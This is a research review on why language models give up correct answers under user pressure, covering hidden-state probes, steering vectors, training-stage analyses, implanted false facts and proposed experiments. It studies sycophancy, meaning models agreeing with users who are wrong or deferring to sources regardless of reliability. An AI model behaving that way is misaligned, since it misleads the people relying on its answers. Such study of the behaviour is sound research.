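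The researchers swapped hidden states inside three of the models between prompts that asked the same question but differed in price or wording. In 18 of 36 comparisons, swaps in both directions moved the decision as predicted. This is causal evidence about how the terms of the offer affect the decision, but it doesn't test the effect of confidence, because each swap stayed within one question.

The adviser's fallibility matters in such experiments too. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) lets six open vision-language models either name the cause of a robot's failure or ask a simulated person a question. The person is deliberately unreliable, because a perfect one would favor asking from the start. One version of the prompt gives the models the costs, and another tells them to ask exactly when their chance of being right is below a calculated threshold. A model that does well only when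 given the rule can judge its own chances but can't work out the rule from the costs. A model that fails with both prompts may be misjudging its chances.

### Taking the choice away from the model

*CATWAY* (2026) cites earlier findings that telling a model how serious its errors would be either hardly changes when it abstains or changes it in the right direction but too little. It proposes a separate software gate that uses an estimate of the model's confidence to decide whether a robot should act, ask or refuse before each action.

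The alternatives within the model have side effects. In the expert study, adding a table of expected scores to the prompt lowered the accuracy of three models' own answers by 6 to 36 percentage points under the original wording. Fine-tuning cut the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%, but made the models more likely to choose differently between offers with the same expected score.

The researchers also tested an external rule on eight models that could consult Qwen3-32B about trivia questions. Choosing between the same two answers, the rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models did. A version that used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence in each question did equally well or slightly better, so the gain came from accounting for Qwen3-32B's accuracy and the charges. The models' stated confidence ratings added nothing, and one model gave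 every question the same rating.

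## What hidden states show when a model gives way

A model can write the same reply whether it was unsure of its answer or was sure but went along with the user. Its hidden states may still differ between the two cases, so several research groups have examined them to find out why models give way. Most of these groups studied small open models, because companies don't release the hidden states of their commercial ones.

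### What a probe can establish

To train a probe for capitulation, researchers run a model on many questions and save its hidden state $h$ at one token and one layer. They label each state by whether the model later gave up its answer, then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{switch} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

matches the labels as well as possible. The test is how well this predicts switching on questions left out of the fit. A simpler method takes the average state when the model switched, subtracts the average state when it didn't, and scores each new case by how far it lies along that direction. Researchers can also steer the model with the same direction.

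A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about switching, but not that the model uses this information. Hidden states also reflect the topic, the length of the prompt and much else, and a probe will pick up anything that happens to correlate with the label.

Output confidence is the most important control when testing whether a probe predicts deference. A model computes its answer probabilities from its hidden states, so a probe can usually recover something close to confidence, and confidence already predicts switching. In Lee's experiments, the probability of the chosen letter predicted capitulation with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80. A probe that scored 0.75 on the same questions might have recovered only that probability. To show that it found something more, the probe and confidence together have to predict switching better than confidence alone.

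### Predicting capitulation before the objection

Lee ran this test on Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2 7B, using hidden states from the last token before the first answer, when the user hadn't yet objected. The test included only cases where the first answer was correct.

| Model and reply limit | AUROC, confidence alone | AUROC, confidence and probe | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 0.747 | 0.804 | +0.057 (0.026 to 0.091) |
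| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 0.797 | 0.841 | +0.044 (0.018 to 0.072) |
| OLMo-2 7B, 256 tokens | 0.754 | 0.806 | +0.052 (0.027 to 0.076) |
| OLMo-2 7B, 1,024 tokens | 0.777 | 0.764 | −0.013 (−0.045 to 0.018) |

The last run had 58 capitulations among 295 right answers, which may be too few to detect a gain. The probe alone did not significantly beat confidence in any run.

The extra information could be something other than uncertainty, such as a readiness to give way, or it could be a better measure of uncertainty than the output probability. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) give some support to the second explanation in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*. They trained regressions on the hidden states of four models, using about 100,000 exam questions, to predict whether each answer was right. For Qwen3-8B, the regressions reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.65 for the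 highest output probability. For the other three models, the gain was less than 0.03. Output probability can therefore miss much of the information about correctness in the hidden states, at least in Qwen3-8B, a close relative of one of Lee's models.

Adding a correctness probe as a third predictor of capitulation would help separate the two explanations. If the capitulation probe then didn't improve the prediction, it was probably detecting uncertainty. Lee built predictors of correctness for a steering experiment but doesn't report this comparison.

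Even a good correctness probe may not measure the model's own uncertainty, because the probe is trained on an answer key that the model doesn't have. For example, the probe could learn that the model is often wrong about law, even if the model doesn't internally represent legal questions as uncertain. Temperature scaling has the same limitation.

### Why other probes gave different results

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found almost no signal of giving way in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. They disputed each answer to a trivia question in four ways: bare doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal and an appeal to what other people said. A model often gave way to some objections to an answer but not to others. The researchers compared its hidden states when it gave way and when it didn't, after the objection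 but before the reply, and averaged the differences over 48 questions for Qwen and 40 for Llama.

In a pilot with 52 replies from 13 questions, the AUROC was 0.81, but it fell to 0.53 when the researchers scored each question with a direction fitted to the others. The higher score was unreliable because each hidden state had 1,536 numbers, enough to separate almost any labelling of 52 examples. In the full study, the AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen, barely above the range that shuffled labels could produce, and 0.55 for Llama, which was within that range. The researchers had decided in advance that a useful direction would need an AUROC of 0.70.

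In a check, the same method perfectly detected whether a prompt contained an objection at all. This rules out a broken method, but the task is too easy to show that the method would find a weak signal.

The null result is also weak evidence about uncertainty. The model's first answer to a question, and its confidence in that answer, are the same whichever objection follows, so comparing replies to the same question removes the differences in confidence that Lee's predictions relied on. A pooled comparison that didn't match replies by question did about as badly (0.56 and 0.58), but without a measure of output confidence, we can't tell whether confidence predicted capitulation in these models.

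He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, report a much stronger signal. They challenged Gemma 3 4B over several turns on multiple-choice mathematics questions and trained a probe at each turn to predict whether the next answer would differ. When the challenge was "Think again", the probe's score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.89 by layer 3 and stayed there. When it was "You are wrong", the score never exceeded 0.58. (The paper describes these scores both as accuracies and as predicted probabilities.)

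A user who writes "Think again" hasn't said that the answer is wrong, so the strong result may concern unstable answers more than deference. A signal that is complete by layer 3 could also come from something superficial. Aamir and Bin Adil found that their easy control direction was also strongest in the first layers, and they attribute much of it to prompt length and format. In a long conversation, the prompt grows with each turn, so a probe could use its length to predict changed answers if answers change more often in some turns than in others.

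| | Lee | Aamir and Bin Adil | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-4B, OLMo-2 7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma 3 4B |
| State read | Before the first answer | After the objection | At each turn, before the next answer |
| Comparison | Between questions | Mainly within a question | Between turns |
| Sample | 500 to 2,000 questions | 313 to 355 replies to 84 to 90 questions | Equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers |
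| Confidence as a baseline | Yes | No | None in the main text |
| Other controls | Layer chosen within the training data | Whole questions held out, shuffled labels, easy control task | Separate test set, no error bars |
| Result | Improves AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 in three of four runs | AUROC of 0.55 and 0.58 | 0.89 for "Think again", at most 0.58 for "You are wrong" |

The larger models gave stronger signals, but the studies differed in so many other ways that this is little evidence that size matters. The researchers also applied different standards. Lee counted a small gain over confidence as a success, while Aamir and Bin Adil wanted a direction strong enough to steer the model.

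### A shared tendency to change answers

If a single tendency to change answers produced both capitulation and self-correction, a probe trained to predict one should also predict the other. Lee trained probes only on wrong first answers, to distinguish those the model corrected from those it kept, then tested whether the same probes could distinguish right first answers the model abandoned from those it kept. The probes used hidden states from just after the objection, before the model replied. The ranges in the table cover the layers tested.

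| Model | Reply limit | AUROC for capitulation | Change when added to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 0.59 to 0.67 | +0.032 to +0.066 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 0.41 to 0.49 | −0.010 to +0.016 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 0.58 to 0.69 | +0.036 to +0.081 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 0.44 to 0.60 | −0.033 to +0.016 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 | 0.57 to 0.68 | +0.009 to +0.032 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 0.53 to 0.58 | −0.013 to −0.004 |

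The probes improved on confidence as a predictor only when the reply limit was short. The limit affected which answers the model changed. It can't have affected the hidden states, because Lee recorded them before the reply began.

A model that defers when unsure would change right and wrong answers alike, since it can't distinguish them. A probe trained on its corrections should therefore detect low confidence and predict its capitulations too. In Qwen3-4B's run with 1,024-token replies, confidence predicted capitulation with an AUROC of 0.80, but the probe trained on corrections did no better than chance. The wrong answers that the model corrected were apparently not the ones it had been least confident in. It may have corrected those for which its reasoning reached the right answer. A lack of training examples probably doesn't explain the probe's failure, because the model made about 147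 corrections in this run and only about 42 in the run with 96-token replies, where the probe did predict capitulation.

Lee also tried to reduce capitulation with a steering vector, the average hidden state for right answers the model kept minus the average for those it abandoned. To save computation, Lee made the Qwen models answer immediately after the objection. In Qwen3-4B, the vector cut capitulation from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut self-correction from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy didn't change. Removing the component this vector shared with the corresponding vector for wrong answers gave the same trade-off.

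The results from the other two models add little support. In Qwen3-8B, the vector at most lowered capitulation from 4.8% to 3.2%, and random vectors of the same size also moved capitulation and self-correction together. In OLMo-2, where Lee limited replies to 256 tokens during steering, the vector did no better than a random one. Lee didn't steer any model with 1,024-token replies. At that length, capitulation and self-correction seem to have separate causes, and a vector might affect one without the other.

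Lee treats the loss of self-correction as a failure to reduce sycophancy selectively. But a vector that raised confidence would have the same effect, because a more confident agent keeps its wrong answers as well as its right ones. A vector for plain stubbornness would too, so we can't tell from the experiment which one Lee found.

Selective steering requires knowing which answers are right. Lee tried adding the vector only when a predictor classified the first answer as right, and in some versions steered the other way when it didn't. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in Qwen3-8B. A perfect predictor would have raised it by 6.9 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B.

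The predictors had an AUROC of 0.81, so when comparing a right answer with a wrong one, they ranked the wrong one higher about one time in five. A model that tried to stand firm only when it was right would have the same difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones, unless its hidden states contain more information about correctness than Lee's predictors found.

### Genuine and sycophantic agreement

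In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked inside several open models for a difference between agreeing with a user who is wrong and agreeing with one who is right. In a typical item, the user says "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and asks what the model thinks. If the model answers 5, its agreement is sycophantic. If the user had said 6 and the model agreed, the agreement would be genuine.

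In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 they were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.07. Praise for the user had a third direction, which the researchers could steer separately. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest side effect on genuine agreement or praise averaged 1.0 point.

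Vennemeyer and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the sentence, when the answer was already in the text. The two kinds of agreement differ in whether that answer is true, so the sycophantic direction may partly represent falsehood. A model may represent a statement as false after writing it without having represented the right answer as true when it generated the statement. The researchers leave open how the direction relates to honesty.

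Their main analysis also excludes uncertainty by design. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly without pressure, so that the researchers don't mistake ignorance for sycophancy. When an unsure model accepts a user's answer, its hidden state might resemble that of genuine agreement, that of sycophantic agreement, or neither. The researchers also tested steering on questions about common misconceptions without this filter. The directions still had largely separate effects, but the researchers didn't compare questions the model was sure about with ones it was unsure about.

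Buchan (*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, 2026) found that a steering vector could affect both sycophantic and non-sycophantic agreement, even though the model represented them differently. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct opposite opinions in separate conversations, such as that cats are better than dogs and the reverse, and counted a topic as sycophantic if the model usually agreed with both. The steering vector was the difference between the model's average hidden states when it disagreed and when it agreed.

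Before steering, the model agreed with 93% of the opinions on sycophantic topics and 96% of true statements such as "the Earth is round." Steering reduced agreement with the opinions by 89% and with the true statements by 14%. The two kinds of agreement lay in different regions of the model's hidden states, but the steering vector overlapped with both about equally. Buchan concludes that researchers may be able to detect a distinction in hidden states without being able to control it.

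The vector is probably imprecise because of how Buchan built it. It contrasts all agreement with all disagreement, while Vennemeyer and colleagues made a separate vector for each kind of agreement. Buchan also steered at layer 8, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement largely share a direction in early layers. The separate regions are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste and the others were facts, so some of the separation may come from the subject matter.

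### Whether the right answer survives

If a model still favours the right answer internally when it gives way, uncertainty is less likely to explain its reply. Lee cites several studies as reporting that the right answer often remains in a model's intermediate states, but two of them give only limited support for that claim.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final output step to the hidden states of earlier layers. This shows which answer the model would give if processing stopped at that layer. On exam questions with no opinion attached, Llama 3.1 8B began to favour the right answer at around layers 16 to 19. When the prompt opened with a user's wrong opinion, the model came to favour the user's option at about the same depth and did not strongly favour the right answer at any layer.

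Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but their measurements are consistent with the right answer never forming under the user's influence. They also swapped hidden states between prompts with and without the opinion, and the model's agreement with the user fell or rose as expected. In Llama, they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last. The state there is already close to a finished answer, so the swap provides little evidence about how the answer arose.

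In reasoning models, researchers can follow the preference between the right answer and the user's from sentence to sentence. Duszenko (2026) did this in *Sycophantic Anchors* with four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on science questions that they usually answered correctly without pressure. In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami suggested a wrong answer about what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates. At first, the model favoured the right answer over the user's, with a log-odds of +5.4. After it wrote a sentence about the village, the figure fell to −2.4, so it already favoured the user's answer by the time it gave way.

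Duszenko located such sentences by restarting the reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. If accuracy was at least 50 percentage points lower after the sentence, it counted as a commitment to the user's answer. Of the sycophantic replies from the Llama-based model, 87% contained a sentence that shifted accuracy this much in either direction, compared with 13% of its correct replies. Duszenko infers that sycophantic reasoning depends on single sentences while correct reasoning is spread over many. But part of this contrast follows from the choice of questions, which the model usually answers correctly. Its accuracy therefore has to fall a long way during reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, but has little room to rise during reasoning that ends in a right one.

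Probes could barely detect these commitments at the end of the prompt, with 55% to 68% accuracy where chance is 50%. At the sentences themselves, accuracy was 73% to 78%. This suggests that the models mostly gave way during their reasoning, not as soon as they read the user's message.

Duszenko also compared the probes with a classifier given only the text. The probes did much better in the Llama-based model (91.9% against 76.7%), about equally well in the two Qwen-based models, and worse in Falcon (67.2% against 75.9%). The comparison therefore gives clear evidence of an internal signal beyond the text in only one of the four models. Duszenko suggests that sycophancy leaves a trace because the model has to suppress the right answer, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

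Written reasoning provides better evidence that a model can retain the right answer when it gives way. Li and colleagues found that when Qwen3-32B gave way with its reasoning mode on, about half of its wrong answers followed reasoning that had reached the right one.

Finding a model's original answer in its hidden states after it gives way doesn't prove that it agreed against its better judgement. On a two-option question, an agent that is 60% sure of C should defer to an adviser who is right 90% of the time and says D. The agent's own evidence still favours C, and a probe trained to read that evidence would find C. To show that the agent was insincere, the probe would have to read what the agent believed after taking the advice into account.

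### Uncertainty at the moment of deferral

None of these studies shows that a model gives way because it is uncertain at that moment. Lee comes closest, using hidden states from before and after the objection and controlling for confidence. But Lee derived the steering vector from whether the model went on to keep or abandon its answer, so the vector could represent anything that differs between those two cases. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues steered Gemma with a vector related to confidence, but Gemma could only answer or abstain and received no advice.

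An experiment could fill this gap by training a confidence probe on questions without a user's opinion and reading it again after the user objects. If low confidence drives deference, the probe should predict when the model switches its answer, and steering towards low confidence should make it switch more often. Both capitulation and self-correction should increase. Lee regards an effect on both as a failure, but here it would support the hypothesis. The increase should also be larger when the adviser is more reliable.

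The theory therefore requires the hidden states to represent the adviser's reliability as well as the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues doubt that they represent reliability. In seven older models, describing the user as a beginner or an expert changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points. In Llama, the average hidden states for the different levels of expertise were also very similar. But similar averages don't rule out a small difference that the model could use, and a probe trained to detect the user's expertise would be a better test. Gemma 3 12B must have represented an adviser's stated accuracy in some form, because it responded strongly to it.

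In such an experiment, a confidence probe trained on prompts without objections might show a loss of confidence when the hidden state has changed only because the user objected. Aamir and Bin Adil could tell with perfect accuracy from the hidden state whether a prompt contained an objection, so an objection clearly changes the state. Researchers would first have to check the probe on conversations in which the user objects but the model's confidence should stay the same, for example because the prompt says that the user is guessing.

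## Learned habits that can look like uncertainty-based deference

Language models learn from text that includes arguments, in which people presumably concede more often when the question is hard or when the other person is an expert or sounds sure. Later training adds feedback from human raters, who tend to prefer replies that agree with them. From this training, a model could develop a habit of conceding when a question looks hard or an objection sounds confident, without comparing its information with the user's.

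This *imitation hypothesis* can account for most of the behaviour that supports the theory. Models are usually less sure of questions that look hard, so a model that has learned to concede on such questions would switch more often when it is less confident. A model that has learned to yield to experts would switch more often when the adviser is more accurate. If writers concede most readily when an expert disputes their answer to a hard question, imitating them could also produce the interaction between confidence and adviser accuracy.

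Wording alone can change an answer. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B on the same 25 facts in five wordings, pairing each fact with a matching falsehood. The model got 18 of the 25 wrong when the question presupposed the falsehood, and one to four wrong with each of the other wordings.

### A push from anyone, even a dog

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) added a hint to exam questions with four options: "A professor thinks the answer is (X)." In other versions, the hint came from the user's friend or dog. The study tested three small reasoning models (Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B) and sampled hundreds of answers to each question with and without the hint. The push, $\Delta$, is how much the hint changes the hinted option's log-odds.

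On average, the hint's push toward an option hardly depended on how likely the model was to choose that option without the hint, as long as that probability was between 10% and 90%. The professor had the largest effect, and the friend and the dog had nearly equal effects. A model with this habit would switch more often when it was unsure, even if the adviser was a dog.

An ideal agent would also show a constant push from any one source, so the test is whether the push has the right size for each source. Suppose an adviser is right with probability $r$ and spreads its errors evenly over the other three options. The correct push is then

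$$\Delta = \log\frac{3r}{1-r},$$

which is about 2.5 for an adviser who is right 80% of the time, zero at 25% and negative below that. Qwen and Gemma moved substantially towards the hinted option even when the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as 25% or zero. They did move away from an option when the hint said that it was not the answer, so they could use negative information when the prompt spelled it out.

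The size of the effect also varied between questions, in much the same way for every source. The dog's and the friend's effects correlated at 0.78 to 0.89 across questions. A dog is no better informed about one exam question than another, so an assessment of the source can't explain this variation.

Training could produce such a push. Suppose a model receives a reward $R$ for choosing the hinted option and a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for departing from its original behaviour. The best policy adds $R/\beta$ to the log-odds of the hinted option, whatever those log-odds were originally. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. It developed a substantial push toward the answers of both sources, though a larger one for the informative source. Rewards can therefore create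 the habit, but the experiment doesn't show that they did so in the three language models, whose training checkpoints weren't available.

### When a habit follows the right rule

A learned habit can still lead to good decisions. People defer to pharmacists about drugs because pharmacists are usually right, and a model that imitates this deference acquires a rule that works. The theory specifies when an agent should defer, not how it should have learned to. The dispute is therefore about whether the habit responds to knowledge or to appearances, which matters most when appearances mislead. A model that weighs knowledge should keep an answer it knows well even if the question looks hard, and should discount a confident objection from someone with a poor record, whereas a model that responds to appearances would give way in both cases.

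Evidence from larger models supports the theory better. Shapira and colleagues had the user and an outside source back different wrong answers in the same prompt. When the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models changed their answers, they sided more often with whichever source the prompt presented as more trustworthy. A user's false claim also had about the same effect whether the prompt said the user would see the answer or only a private grader would. This counts against the idea that the models were trying to please the user. It doesn't rule out a habit learned from earlier approval, because such a habit could operate regardless of who would see the answer.

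Shapira and colleagues also gave models questions they had first answered wrongly, along with a suggestion of the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a trustworthy source. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the trustworthy source's advice, which deserved more weight. Prompts that discouraged sycophancy lowered the adoption rates for both sources, which suggests that they made models more stubborn without making them much better at choosing whom to believe.

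Models may have separate habits for deferring to users and to cited sources. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) found that a single note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source overturned 45% to 88% of right answers in seven of eight models. In three families of open models, removing a source-related direction from the hidden states cut compliance with such notes by 65 to 80 percentage points. Removing the user-related direction had a much smaller effect on this compliance, but a much larger effect than removing the source-related direction on agreement with users. Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, found that zeroing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made models less responsive to reliable sources. The two results are compatible if different cues trigger the same updating process, but neither study tested this.

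### The objection and the answer it names

A user who says "You're wrong, it's Hopper" both disputes the model's answer and supplies another. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested these two parts separately. Models answered short factual questions without multiple-choice options, and the user's next message objected, named an answer, did both or did neither. The table gives the counts for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions, of which it first answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly.

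| User's second message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Objects, names no answer | 12 | 71 |
| Names the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and names the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Names a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

(Most of the right answers "lost" after the user named the right answer are scoring errors, in which the first answer was a variant of the same name.)

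Tran concludes that when an objection names an answer, the named answer accounts for almost all of the effect. This is true of repairs, where naming the right answer fixed 57 errors and adding an objection fixed only eight more. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, an objection that named the right answer repaired 48 to 116 answers out of 200, while asking again repaired at most 11. The range of 48 to 116 comes from automatic scoring, and a closer reading of one model's answers reduced its count from 49 to 39.

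The conclusion doesn't hold for answers that were initially right. An objection that didn't name another answer made Qwen2.5-7B abandon 60% of its right answers, almost as many as a plain statement of a wrong answer did. The effects of the objection and the wrong answer also don't simply add up, because a wrong answer made the model abandon fewer right answers when it came with an objection. An objection alone made the model likely to change its answer, and the named answer determined what it changed to.

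Many experiments combine the two parts. In the uncertainty study MUSE, the user always offered a new option, and in PARROT an expert always asserted one. A higher switch rate on uncertain questions could mean that the model deferred to the speaker, that it copied the offered answer more readily when it had no strong answer of its own, or that it recognised the offered answer. Phi-4 corrected 50 answers when the user objected and named the right one, but gave up only eight correct answers when the user objected and named a wrong one. A model that half remembers a fact could do this without judging how much the user knows. Experiments should therefore report results for all four kinds of message separately, as Tran does.

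The results may not carry over to questions that a model can answer by reasoning. In Lee's test, Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong exam answers after a bare objection, but it had four options to choose from and up to 1,024 tokens to reason. Tran asked for brief answers to questions that depend mainly on memory, and extra thought seldom retrieves a missing fact. Outside evidence helped mainly when it contained that fact. Among errors that had survived a second attempt, a sentence retrieved from reference documents corrected 90 of 111 when it included the right answer and 20 of 330 when it didn't.

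Tran also trained a probe to predict whether first answers were right, then applied it unchanged after the user's reply. This comes close to testing whether confidence falls when a model gives way. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose both when the model repeated a wrong answer and when it adopted the right one. Its AUROC for correctness fell from 0.85 to 0.65 after the user argued for a wrong answer. The probe seems to have tracked the answer the model was currently giving more than whether that answer was correct. On questions left out of the probe's training, the pattern held in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not in four other models.

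### When the behaviour appears in training

Training usually begins with predicting general text, which produces a *base model*. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it to imitate example replies, and *preference training* rewards the replies that people or other models prefer. If preference training caused the link between confidence and switching, the link should be missing from checkpoints saved before that stage.

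Yao and colleagues followed five families of models through these stages. When a user's claim came before the question, every base model gave up its loosely held answers more often than its firmly held ones. Sensitivity to confidence therefore appears before either supervised fine-tuning or preference training. But firmly held answers have a larger lead over other answers, which may be enough to explain the result without the models using their confidence.

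The base models also gave more weight to more credible sources, such as a professor over a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons on four datasets and found that base and released models agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. However, merely writing "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's endorsement. In the base models, the unreliable stranger's endorsement had about the same effect as this bare mention. Much of the apparent deference may therefore be a tendency to choose an option that the prompt has just mentioned.

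In conversation, base models yielded less to a bare objection than released models did. The released models gave up more than half of their low-confidence correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most confident ones. In the Tülu-3 family, yielding was highest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo-2, yielding rose at each later stage. Preference training can therefore strengthen or weaken this tendency to yield, but it doesn't create it.

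Later training can also make a model give up answers it is confident in. When the user named an alternative during a conversation, the Mistral base model never gave up the answers it was most confident in, while the released version gave up nearly all of them. Base models also differ from one another, as the Llama 3.1 base model gave up about half of its answers at every level of confidence.

Huang and Cai planted the verdicts "wrong" and "acceptable" in turn on each moral scenario, such as one in which a narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Let $P(r,u)$ be the probability that the model's next verdict is "wrong", where $r$ is the planted verdict and $u$ is the user's message. With $W$ for "wrong" and $A$ for "acceptable", their measure of *deference* is

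$$\delta = \tfrac14\bigl[P(W,W) + P(A,W) - P(W,A) - P(A,A)\bigr].$$

This is half the average difference that the user's stated verdict makes. Their measure of *capitulation* is the extra probability of abandoning the planted verdict after an opposing opinion, compared with a neutral remark:

$$S_{\mathrm{op}} = \tfrac12 \sum_{r \in \{W,A\}} \bigl[\mathrm{flip}(r,\text{opposing}) - \mathrm{flip}(r,\text{neutral})\bigr].$$

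Suppose the planted verdict is "wrong", and the model repeats it with probability 0.8 after a neutral remark, 0.9 after the user agrees and 0.3 after the user disagrees. Deference is $(0.9-0.3)/2 = 0.3$. Capitulation is the probability of abandoning the verdict after disagreement minus the probability of abandoning it after a neutral remark, or $0.7-0.2 = 0.5$. Unlike the capitulation rate in studies with known answers, this capitulation measure counts any abandoned verdict, including a bad one.

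The OLMo-3 7B base model scored 0.42 for deference and 0.54 for capitulation. Its capitulation had jumped earlier in training, when instruction-style text entered the data. This fits the imitation hypothesis, because such text contains examples of assistant replies. Deference rose over the same period, and capitulation to bare challenges rose about 2,000 training steps later. But Apertus 8B also had such text in its pretraining data and yielded little until supervised fine-tuning. Huang and Cai caution that they can't identify the cause, because data, objectives and training time change together.

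They examined which questions made each model yield, but didn't sort the results by the model's confidence. For each question, they measured in log-odds how much the user's pressure shifted the model's answer, then removed the part predictable from its answers without pressure. In six released models, the checkpoint after preference training predicted 85% to 98% of the remaining pattern for opposing opinions, while the base model predicted at most 15%. On the peanut question, an opposing opinion raised the chance of abandoning the planted verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own release of the same base model.

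If a model weighed the user's opinion in the same way every time, that opinion would shift its answers by about the same amount on every question, unless the model had reason to think the user knew more about some questions than others. Two models trained from the same base should also know much the same things, so the large differences in how much they defer suggest that later training teaches models to defer on particular questions or in response to particular wordings.

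### Separating knowledge from appearance

Researchers can first check how well a question's surface features predict deference. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares every hidden-state probe with a classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such as its length, subject, keywords and any year it mentions. A deference experiment could include the same comparison. If these features predict switching as well as the model's confidence does, the experiment gives no reason to prefer confidence as the explanation. The abstention study by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues included controls of this kind.

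Matching questions on difficulty is a stricter test. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used hidden states from early in a model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be right. Once the predictions accounted for difficulty, the hidden states added little across questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. An experimenter studying deference could likewise collect several first answers to one question, given with different levels of confidence, and challenge each of them. The experiment would need a control without an objection, because Huang and Zhang found that models often abandon a rarely given answer simply by returning to their usual one.

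A more direct method is to change what the model knows and keep the question the same. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They either trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the fact or only described the fact in the prompt. A second model then argued against the fact for four turns. The model mostly kept the beliefs it had been trained on, except for some that contradicted basic science, but it often gave up the ones it had been given in the prompt.

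This comparison keeps the question fixed, and the result fits the idea that better-established knowledge is harder to dislodge. However, Slocum and colleagues were studying how deeply a model believes an implanted fact, so they didn't compare deference with measured confidence or vary what the adviser knew. The documents may also have taught the model how to defend the fact, since it often cited supporting details from them.

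If the adviser is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, deference is worthwhile on some questions. This alone can't separate habit from judgement, because a model that can't check the answer would respond the same way to right and wrong suggestions. The adviser also needs a track record that the model can learn from, preferably linked to a marker that has no established meaning in ordinary text.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether models learn from such records. In each of 324 invented scenarios, a model made three decisions in a row about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The researchers could calculate the best decision at each step because the prompt gave the rules and prices and the model saw how the partner performed. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision at all three steps in 97% of scenarios, and the other six models did so in 57%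 to 82%.

The models were better at responding to a record in the right direction than by the right amount. In 36 pairs of decisions with different histories or rules, Claude Sonnet 5 always changed its decision when it should have and kept it otherwise, but both decisions were the best available in only 86% of pairs. It also paid for a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where testing wasn't worth the price. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

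GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows that a recent model can use evidence about a partner without relying on a familiar title. But Chu and Huang gave the model the rules for the calculation, and they didn't vary how sure it was of a fact. Their benchmark tests how a model judges its partner's reliability. Implanting facts in a model could test whether its own certainty also affects when it defers.

### An experiment that varies both sides

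Suppose an experimenter invents 400 facts with two possible answers each, such as whether a fictional bridge opened in 1911 or 1934. One copy of a model trains on documents about the first 200 facts, and a second copy trains on documents about the rest. The experimenter adjusts the training until each copy answers about 80% of the questions on its studied facts correctly, with calibrated confidence. It can only guess on the others. Both copies get the same questions in the same words, but only one copy has studied the fact behind each question. If the training also makes a copy more stubborn in general, this should affect both halves of its questions.

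The advisers wear green or grey badges. The model first sees how advisers of each colour answered 20 settled questions. Green advisers got 19 right and grey advisers got 13. The colours swap between sessions, so neither colour always marks the more accurate advisers. In the test, the advisers are right at the same rates, 95% and 65%, and always object in the same words. The experimenter also runs a control conversation without the objection and subtracts its switch rate from the test's. The table shows what each account predicts when the adviser disputes the model's answer.

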